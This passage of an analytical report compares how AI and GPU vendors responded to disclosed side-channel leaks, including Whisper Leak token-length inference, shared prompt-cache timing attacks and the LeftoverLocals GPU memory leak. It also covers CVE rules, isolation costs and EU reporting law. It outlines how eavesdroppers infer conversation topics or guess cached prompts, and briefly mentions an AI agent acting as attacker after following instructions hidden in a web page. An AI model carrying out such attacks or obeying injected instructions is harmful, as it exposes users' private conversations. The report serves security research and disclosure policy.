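A single response time does not describe a vendor with many products well. The table gives two figures for AMD, and for some older consumer cards AMD was still aiming for October 2025, which would be 25 months. OpenAI's two-month figure may also be incomplete. If its early 2024 fix covered only ChatGPT, API customers waited 18 months for padding.

Some of these dates are when an outsider checked for a fix, which the vendor may have made earlier. Apple could have patched the iPad at any time before Trail of Bits retested it. The upper limit of 15 months for Fireworks comes from *CacheProbe*, whose tests ended on December 8, 2025, but the company may have separated its customers' caches a year earlier.

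Other vendors have no response time to measure because they were already partly protected by accident. Google reported no fix for Whisper Leak, but it already sent many tokens at once, and the attack scored lower against every Gemini model tested than against Azure's GPT-4o mini with padding. The scores come from different data sets, so the comparison is rough, but Google's users don't seem to have been worse off than Azure's. A ranking by response speed would still put Google last or leave it out.

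The biggest distortion comes from vendors that researchers don't name. The four known lags after Whisper Leak are two, two, three and four months, with a median of two and a half. But McDonald and Bar Or tested models from 11 hosts. If they notified all 11 companies and only the four named ones had acted by November, the middle company, the sixth fastest, would still have had no fix after five months, so the true median would be at least twice the apparent one. The middle company would also have had no fix if they notified 28 separate companies.

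McDonald and Bar Or write that the companies that refused gave "various rationales", but do not publish the names or the reasons. Withholding them does little to protect users, because the paper already shows how well the attack worked against each model and names the companies with fixes. An attacker can therefore guess which services are still exposed. A customer choosing a provider would benefit from knowing which companies refused and why.

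Gu and colleagues also withheld vendors' names, and that information has been hard to find since. *CacheProbe* states that most providers have separated customers' caches since the Stanford audit. That may be true, but the only evidence of a change is Fahey's result for Fireworks.

### Grading openness

Openness needs its own scale because a vendor can be open or secretive at any speed. The scale below grades what a customer could learn from the vendor about a fix, not the fix itself.

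| Grade | What the vendor made public | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A notice naming the leak and the products or versions with a fix | Cloudflare, AMD, Imagination, Google for ChromeOS, vLLM, Microsoft for Azure in 2025 |
| 3 | Documentation saying what the protection is for, but not which disclosure prompted it or when it began | OpenAI's padding in 2025, Fireworks |
| 2 | Confirmation of a change, without the leak or many of the affected products | Apple, Qualcomm, Anthropic's workspace caches |
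| 1 | Nothing specific; researchers report the fix | OpenAI and Microsoft on token lengths in 2024, OpenAI's embedding cache, xAI, Mistral |
| 0 | Nothing, and nobody else has reported a fix by name | The other five cache providers, OpenRouter |

A vendor with a grade of 0 may still have responded. At least five providers acted after the Stanford audit, so even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks were three of them, at least two of the cache providers with a grade of 0 must have changed something, if only their documentation.

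Cloudflare and AMD both earn a 4, but AMD's customers needed the information more. Cloudflare's padding protected people even if they never read its post. Administrators have to switch AMD's protection on, and AMD's bulletin is the only warning many of them will get. AMD states this requirement plainly and kept revising the bulletin for 18 months.

Cloudflare was less careful in describing the limits of its fix. It wrote of "fully patching" the vulnerability and said that, with padding, the attacker "essentially loses the required input signal". Random padding proved weaker than that when Microsoft tested it the following year. Cloudflare's post also omits the dates when the researchers first got in touch and when Workers AI began padding, so the six-week limit depends on the researchers' timeline.

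OpenAI left its padding out of the release notes but explained it in reference pages such as *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, which describes the streaming settings in its Java library. Those pages are a sensible place to tell developers what happens if they turn padding off, but they don't help someone who used an application in July 2025 and wants to know whether an eavesdropper could have identified the topic of their conversation.

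OpenAI's customers had even less information about the embedding cache. A company that had sent confidential files to the model could have learned only from the audit that strangers had been able to test guesses about those files, and that OpenAI had stopped this.

Microsoft was more open about its own fix than about other vendors' responses. In Microsoft's announcement, McDonald and Bar Or praise an "industry-wide response" and name the four companies that acted. In their paper, they call the responses "mixed" and report the refusals and the companies that never replied. A reader who saw only the announcement could easily conclude that nearly every vendor had fixed the leak. But Microsoft, unlike the other vendors, also gave its customers a published measurement of how well the attack worked with and without its padding.

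OpenAI's response to a direct leak in March 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, is a useful comparison. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that a server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday triggered a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used to fetch stored user data. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took the service offline the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on March 22 in a message that Security Affairs reproduced. Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data* dates the company's findings to that Friday, four days after the leak. OpenAI published the cause, the period and the kinds of data involved, and contacted the affected subscribers. That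 response would score a 4, compared with a 1 for its token-length fix a year later. The comparison is a little unfair, because users had already posted screenshots of the leak on Reddit and OpenAI could identify whom to notify from its own records, whereas someone who records encrypted traffic leaves no comparable evidence in a vendor's records.

### Why hosted services often have no CVE number

The GPU memory leak and the vLLM cache leak both have CVE numbers. Cloudflare's post lists none for the token-length leak, and neither Microsoft's announcement of Whisper Leak nor the paper itself lists one. The usual reason for the difference is that a number helps the owner of a laptop or a vLLM server find the right update, while Cloudflare's customers have nothing to install.

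The catalog's rules used to reinforce this. *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1* (Seifried and Chin, 2018) discussed the catalog's exclusion of cloud flaws. For a time afterward, only the provider could assign or request a number for a flaw in its own service. Version 4.0 of the rules, which VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates to August 8, 2024, banned refusing a number merely because a product runs in the cloud. The GPU and token-length disclosures came before that change, but the Stanford team's notices and Whisper Leak came after it, so the old restriction can't explain why Whisper Leak has no number.

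The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on August 25, 2026. It recommends that an authority disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if someone other than the supplier has to act or assess a risk. A vendor that has already fixed a modest leak on its own servers can reasonably decide that neither condition applies.

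Microsoft assigns CVE numbers to some cloud flaws that it has already fixed, such as CVE-2024-35260, which it marks as requiring no customer action. But it rated Whisper Leak a moderate risk, which may have fallen short of significant harm.

There is still a good case for a number, because other people had risks to assess. Padding can't protect traffic that an eavesdropper recorded before October 2025, so a dissident who had used an Azure chatbot would want to know about the earlier exposure. OpenAI also tells developers to turn padding off only if they trust the network, which requires them to assess the risk.

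Another authority can still assign a number to a flaw after a vendor refuses. The authority with the closest responsibility for a product, often the vendor, gets the first chance. If the flaw is public and that authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must get another authority to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The Whisper Leak researchers could have used this route after publishing, but they don't say whether they did.

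Shared caches also raise the question of whether a default setting can be a vulnerability. The 2026 rules expand the guidance on this. Authorities should generally treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, especially if its effect is surprising or poorly documented, but they may exempt one that is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". An undocumented cache shared among all customers would probably qualify for a number. The organization-wide caches that OpenAI and Anthropic had documented might not, and Gu and colleagues drew a similar distinction. A provider could therefore strengthen its case for an exemption by documenting a shared cache more clearly, without changing who shares it.

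A CVE entry would have given customers of hosted services some of the details missing from the lower-graded responses. Each entry must name at least one affected product and should identify the fixed versions. If a hosted service has no version numbers, its entry can use dates instead, and a tag shows that the product exists only as a hosted service. An entry for OpenAI's 2024 token-length fix might have clarified whether the fix covered the API.

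CVE-2023-4969 covers the GPU memory leak in chips from several companies, although current CVE rules recommend separate numbers for products that don't share the vulnerable code. Anyone who looks up the number has to work out whether it refers to Apple's unannounced patch, Qualcomm's firmware update or an AMD setting that is still off.

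## What the responses suggest about vendor incentives

Vendors' fixes ranged from padding that is on by default to an AMD setting that an administrator has to find and turn on. The differences could reflect the cost of the fix, who the leak harms, outside pressure, and how serious the vendor thought the leak was.

The evidence can't establish which incentives drove vendors' responses. Only about 20 responses can be compared, and for many of them the date or the default is unknown. The explanations also overlap. Cloudflare had an easy fix, a report through its bug bounty program and an approaching publication date, so its quick response fits almost any explanation. The most useful comparisons are between vendors that heard about the same leak from the same researchers.

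### What each fix costs

Padding uses extra bandwidth, which McDonald and Bar Or say usually matters less to providers than delay or computing power. Separate caches and AMD's isolation mode, which makes programs take turns, both reduce the computing power available.

The defaults roughly track the overhead of each protection. Among vendors whose defaults are known, all that added padding turned it on for everyone, while AMD left its high-overhead protection off. Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination fixed the same GPU leak without requiring users to change a setting, which seems to count against this explanation. But phones rarely run two demanding GPU programs at once, so making the programs take turns would rarely slow them much.

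The responses to Whisper Leak are harder to explain by cost. Padding a message costs every host about the same, yet only four companies are known to have fixed the leak. Cost seems to be a better predictor of how a vendor sets up a fix than of whether it makes one.

### Why vendors narrow a cache instead of switching it off

Caching benefits both vendors and customers. According to *CacheProbe*, OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input on its GPT-5 models, and Google matches this discount on Gemini 2.5 and 3.0. Fireworks' default discount is 50%, and the company says caching can cut the time to first token by up to 80%.

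Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly sends the growing history of a session back to the model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a Claude Code engineer said the team built the whole product around prompt caching. A high cache hit rate lowers costs and lets Anthropic offer subscribers more generous usage limits, so the team monitors the rate and declares a "SEV", an urgent service incident, if it falls too low. Willison posted the statement on February 20, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic limited each cache to one workspace.

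Those two decisions are compatible because most of the savings come from a customer's own repeated text. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyzed real requests to Alibaba's cloud. With unlimited storage, a cache could have supplied 62% of the text blocks in a consumer workload and 54% in a business one. Requests rarely reused another user's text. Business customers usually wrote their own system prompts and sent them repeatedly, so they mostly reused their own text.

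The table works through an example using the 62% figure and a 90% discount. It assumes that one hit in 20 came from another customer's text, a made-up figure.

| Cache policy | Input supplied by the cache | Tokens to process per 100 sent | Customer's bill per $1 of uncached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all customers | 62% | 38 | $0.44 |
| Separate for each customer | 59% | 41 | $0.47 |
| Off | 0% | 100 | $1.00 |

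Narrowing the cache increases the text a provider has to process by about 8%, while switching it off multiplies that text by 2.6 and more than doubles the customer's bill for input. A vendor that wants to close the leak therefore has a strong reason to narrow the cache rather than switch it off.

Giving each account a separate cache reduces throughput more when many customers send the same text. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, found that a fully loaded system with separate caches kept 95% of the throughput of full sharing on one workload, but only 80% on another in which more of the reuse crossed accounts. A provider that needed 100 GPUs with full sharing would need about 105 for the first workload and 125 for the second.

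*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a larger penalty. Its system, which separates only the sensitive parts of prompts, handled 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as a fully divided cache. One test workload began every request with the same system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, which is close to the worst case for separation.

Alibaba's data are from December 2024 and February 2025. Coding agents now begin many customers' requests with the same long public instructions, so keeping customers' caches separate may cost more today than those data suggest.

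These costs help explain why vendors usually stop at the account or workspace. Giving every request its own salt would protect colleagues from each other but prevent all cache reuse. Isonomy keeps one shared cache and delays each reply until it would have been ready without the hidden hit. In tests, it kept 98% of the throughput of full sharing. It also bills the customer as if the hit had not happened, so the vendor keeps the savings. That could make strong isolation attractive to vendors, though customers would lose some of their discounts and faster replies.

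### Who is harmed, and who can tell

A vendor has more reason to fix a leak if its own paying customers are harmed and can tell. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day users saw other people's chat titles. Side-channel leaks are rarely so visible. One problem the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is meant to address is that users lack the information they need to choose secure digital products. If customers can't tell a leaky service from a safe one, the safe one gains little business from its extra spending.

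Fireworks fits this explanation best. It separates caches by default on its shared service, where the people at risk are its own customers, but not on dedicated deployments, where the people at risk are the customer's users.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's defaults also leave people who share an account or workspace exposed to one another. In a laboratory test, Sun and Xiao gave an attacker access to the victim's account and a list of eight possible prompts. Even with caches separated by account, the attacker picked the right prompt 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The attacker could be a curious colleague or an AI agent following malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

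Who was harmed doesn't easily explain why Cloudflare, OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft added padding. It protects people who will almost certainly never know whether somebody recorded their traffic, many of whom use an application built by the vendor's customer. The vendors may have expected business customers to read about the research, but in that case publicity mattered more than who was harmed.

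### Deadlines, reporters and rivals

Publication dates seem to have prompted several companies to act or reply. Apple first answered Trail of Bits three days before the firm published LeftoverLocals, and Google updated ChromeOS on the day of publication. Cloudflare announced its padding on the day Weiss and colleagues went public.

AMD missed the same deadline by four months. Publicity had no visible effect on OpenRouter either, whose customers still shared caches after Fahey presented his results.

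Vendors may respond more readily when the person reporting a vulnerability is well known. Four companies fixed Whisper Leak after hearing from Microsoft's researchers, while OpenRouter stopped replying to Fahey, an individual academic. But Cloudflare acted within about six weeks when a university team reported the token-length attack, and several companies never answered Microsoft. A bug bounty may matter as much as a famous employer, because it gives unknown researchers an established way to reach the right engineers.

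Microsoft (2025) wrote that Azure had "mirrored" OpenAI's padding field, which is direct evidence that one vendor copied another. A rival's working fix saves design work and makes it harder to argue that the fix is impractical. But Cloudflare had published a working design in March 2024, and Mistral and Azure did not add padding to the models tested until about a year and a half later. Cloudflare's example was apparently not enough to prompt them without a new report.

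### Does disclosure make vendors patch faster?

Economists studied this question long before chatbots. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerability reports. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch at a given moment if it has not done so already. They found that making a flaw public raised this likelihood nearly two and a half times:

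h(public) ≈ 2.5 × h(secret)

If a vendor has a 2% chance each day of patching an undisclosed flaw, the average wait for a patch is 50 days. If publishing the flaw raises that chance to 5%, the average wait falls to 20 days. These percentages are invented to illustrate the size of the estimated effect, a 2.5-fold increase in the daily chance of a patch.

The blog The Shape of Code (2016) used Arora and colleagues' data from 2001 to 2003 to plot how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws remained unpatched, and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. Such a simple plot can mislead if the flaws that become public differ from those that stay private. For example, vendors may hurry to fix the most dangerous flaws while they are still secret. Arora and colleagues' model handles this better because it also estimates the effect of severity, but it can't rule out every other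 difference between the two groups.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret. That deadline affects both how soon the vendor releases a patch and how good the patch is, so a short deadline could produce a quick but incomplete fix. OpenAI's 2024 response to the token-length leak may be an example, if it protected ChatGPT but not the API.

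The estimate of two and a half probably does not apply to hosted services. It measures the effect of publication, but most of the hosted services with known fix dates acted before the researchers published. The expectation of publicity probably mattered more to them. A hosted service can also meet a deadline more easily than a company whose customers must install a patch, because it can protect all its customers at once.

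After the disclosure date, pressure to fix a leak may fade faster for a hosted service than for a software company. Anyone can check whether a software company has released a patch, but outsiders have to repeat the experiment to learn whether a hosted service still leaks. The study also can't be repeated properly for hosted services because their fix dates aren't public.

Some of the study's other findings don't match the cases here. Arora and colleagues found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, but vLLM, which is open source, may have taken about eight months to offer a salt, while OpenAI closed its cache leak in under five. They also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, but LeftoverLocals went through CERT/CC and had some of the longest known delays. With so few cases, the difficulty of fixing hardware could easily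 account for those delays.

### The case for declining

In Arora and colleagues' data, vendors were also more responsive to severe flaws. A company could reasonably have given these leaks low priority.

Whisper Leak requires access to the victim's connection, reveals only a probable topic, and might produce mostly false alarms if an internet provider used it on all its customers' traffic. A government that already suspects someone may find it easier to seize their phone or demand records from the vendor. iTnews reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

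Padding is only a partial fix, and the vendor has to keep paying for the extra bandwidth it uses. Engineers who work on padding can't spend that time on flaws that let an intruder read conversations directly.

The argument is similar for shared caches. Pennas and colleagues found that the timing gap between hits and misses shrank with shorter shared text, smaller models and faster GPUs. The gap almost disappeared when a server was busy, because requests spent much longer in the queue than caching saved. A large commercial service might therefore leak less than a lightly used laboratory server.

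Sun and Xiao's tests on live services support this view for one kind of attack. Their earlier work had shown that an attacker could detect a cache hit by timing other requests waiting behind it. In *Isonomy*, they tested whether customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could detect each other's work. One test account sent a prompt of either roughly 100,000 tokens or 64 tokens, while another timed its own short requests. Those times did not differ between the two prompt sizes beyond measurement noise. This makes the indirect attack much less worrying on those services, but it doesn't rule out a direct one, in which an attacker who shares a cache with strangers guesses a prompt and times the reply.

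This case is weakest where it assumes that harm is rare because few attackers can observe the traffic. Few organizations can watch an internet provider's traffic, but each of them can watch millions of people. For a dissident, the government with that access may be the attacker they fear. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, since eavesdropping leaves no trace.

Busy servers also have quiet periods, and an attacker can wait for one. Pennas and colleagues ran an automated detector on four public collections of prompts and found personal information in 19% to 76% of them. Those figures probably overstate the number of real secrets, since the detector could count a famous politician's name as personal information, but they suggest that cached prompts often contain something worth guessing.

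The severity of the leak could explain how Google and Amazon responded to Whisper Leak. Their models were among the least exposed, and the researchers reported no fix from either company. Severity doesn't explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba, Groq and Lambda, which hosted some of the most exposed models, also had no reported fix. It also doesn't explain why AMD responded more slowly to a leak that can expose the words of a conversation than OpenAI did to one that reveals only the topic. The companies that declined to fix Whisper Leak may have judged it minor, but they haven't made their reasons public.

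### What vendors must report by law

Until recently, vendors had few legal duties to disclose flaws. According to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), companies had mainly shared such information voluntarily. That changed for many products on September 11, 2026, when the Cyber Resilience Act's first reporting duties took effect. They apply to products sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based.

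According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month. The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

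Whether the act covers a language model depends on how the user reaches it. The act applies to hardware and to software that runs on the user's side. It also covers a manufacturer's remote service if the product needs that service to work. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explaining the Commission's July 2026 guidance, says a phone app is a product but a website that someone opens only in a browser generally is not. The table applies these rules to the kinds of systems in this history.

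| System | Likely position under the act |
|---|---|
| A GPU and its drivers | Covered |
| A chatbot company's own phone app | Covered, along with the company's servers that the app needs |
| The same chatbot, opened only in a browser | Generally not covered |
| A model that an app's developer rents from another company | Generally not covered, because the app's maker is not responsible for developing it |
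| Free serving software such as vLLM | Not treated as a commercial product if nobody charges for it, though an organization that supports it may have lighter duties |

Two people could therefore have the same conversation with the same model, one in an app and one in a browser, and only the app user would be using a product the act covers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, so a court could interpret the act's scope differently.

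Even for a covered product, the duty would probably not have applied to any of the disclosures described here. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Researchers' attacks on their own test accounts don't count as malicious use. Recording encrypted replies to eavesdrop on them would count, but the vendor would be unlikely to have any evidence of it. The rule for severe incidents covers events that can damage a product's ability to protect sensitive data, which fits something like ChatGPT's exposure of chat titles better than a laboratory result.

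According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer that first learns after September 11, 2026 that someone is exploiting a flaw must report it, even if it already knew about the flaw. If AMD discovered after that date that an attacker was using LeftoverLocals against a GPU it had sold in the EU, it would have 24 hours to send a warning.

In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires cloud services above a certain size to report incidents, and the GDPR requires companies to report breaches of personal data. A provider that quietly fixes a leak after a researcher discloses it privately may have neither to report.

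The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect on December 11, 2027, and could influence defaults more. Orrick explains that manufacturers will have to judge risks against a legal standard of security and can't rely on their own risk tolerance or on cost. They will also generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. A chip maker that leaves a protection off because it slows the GPU would then need to show that the product is secure enough without it. A company that offers a chatbot only through a browser would generally face no such requirement.
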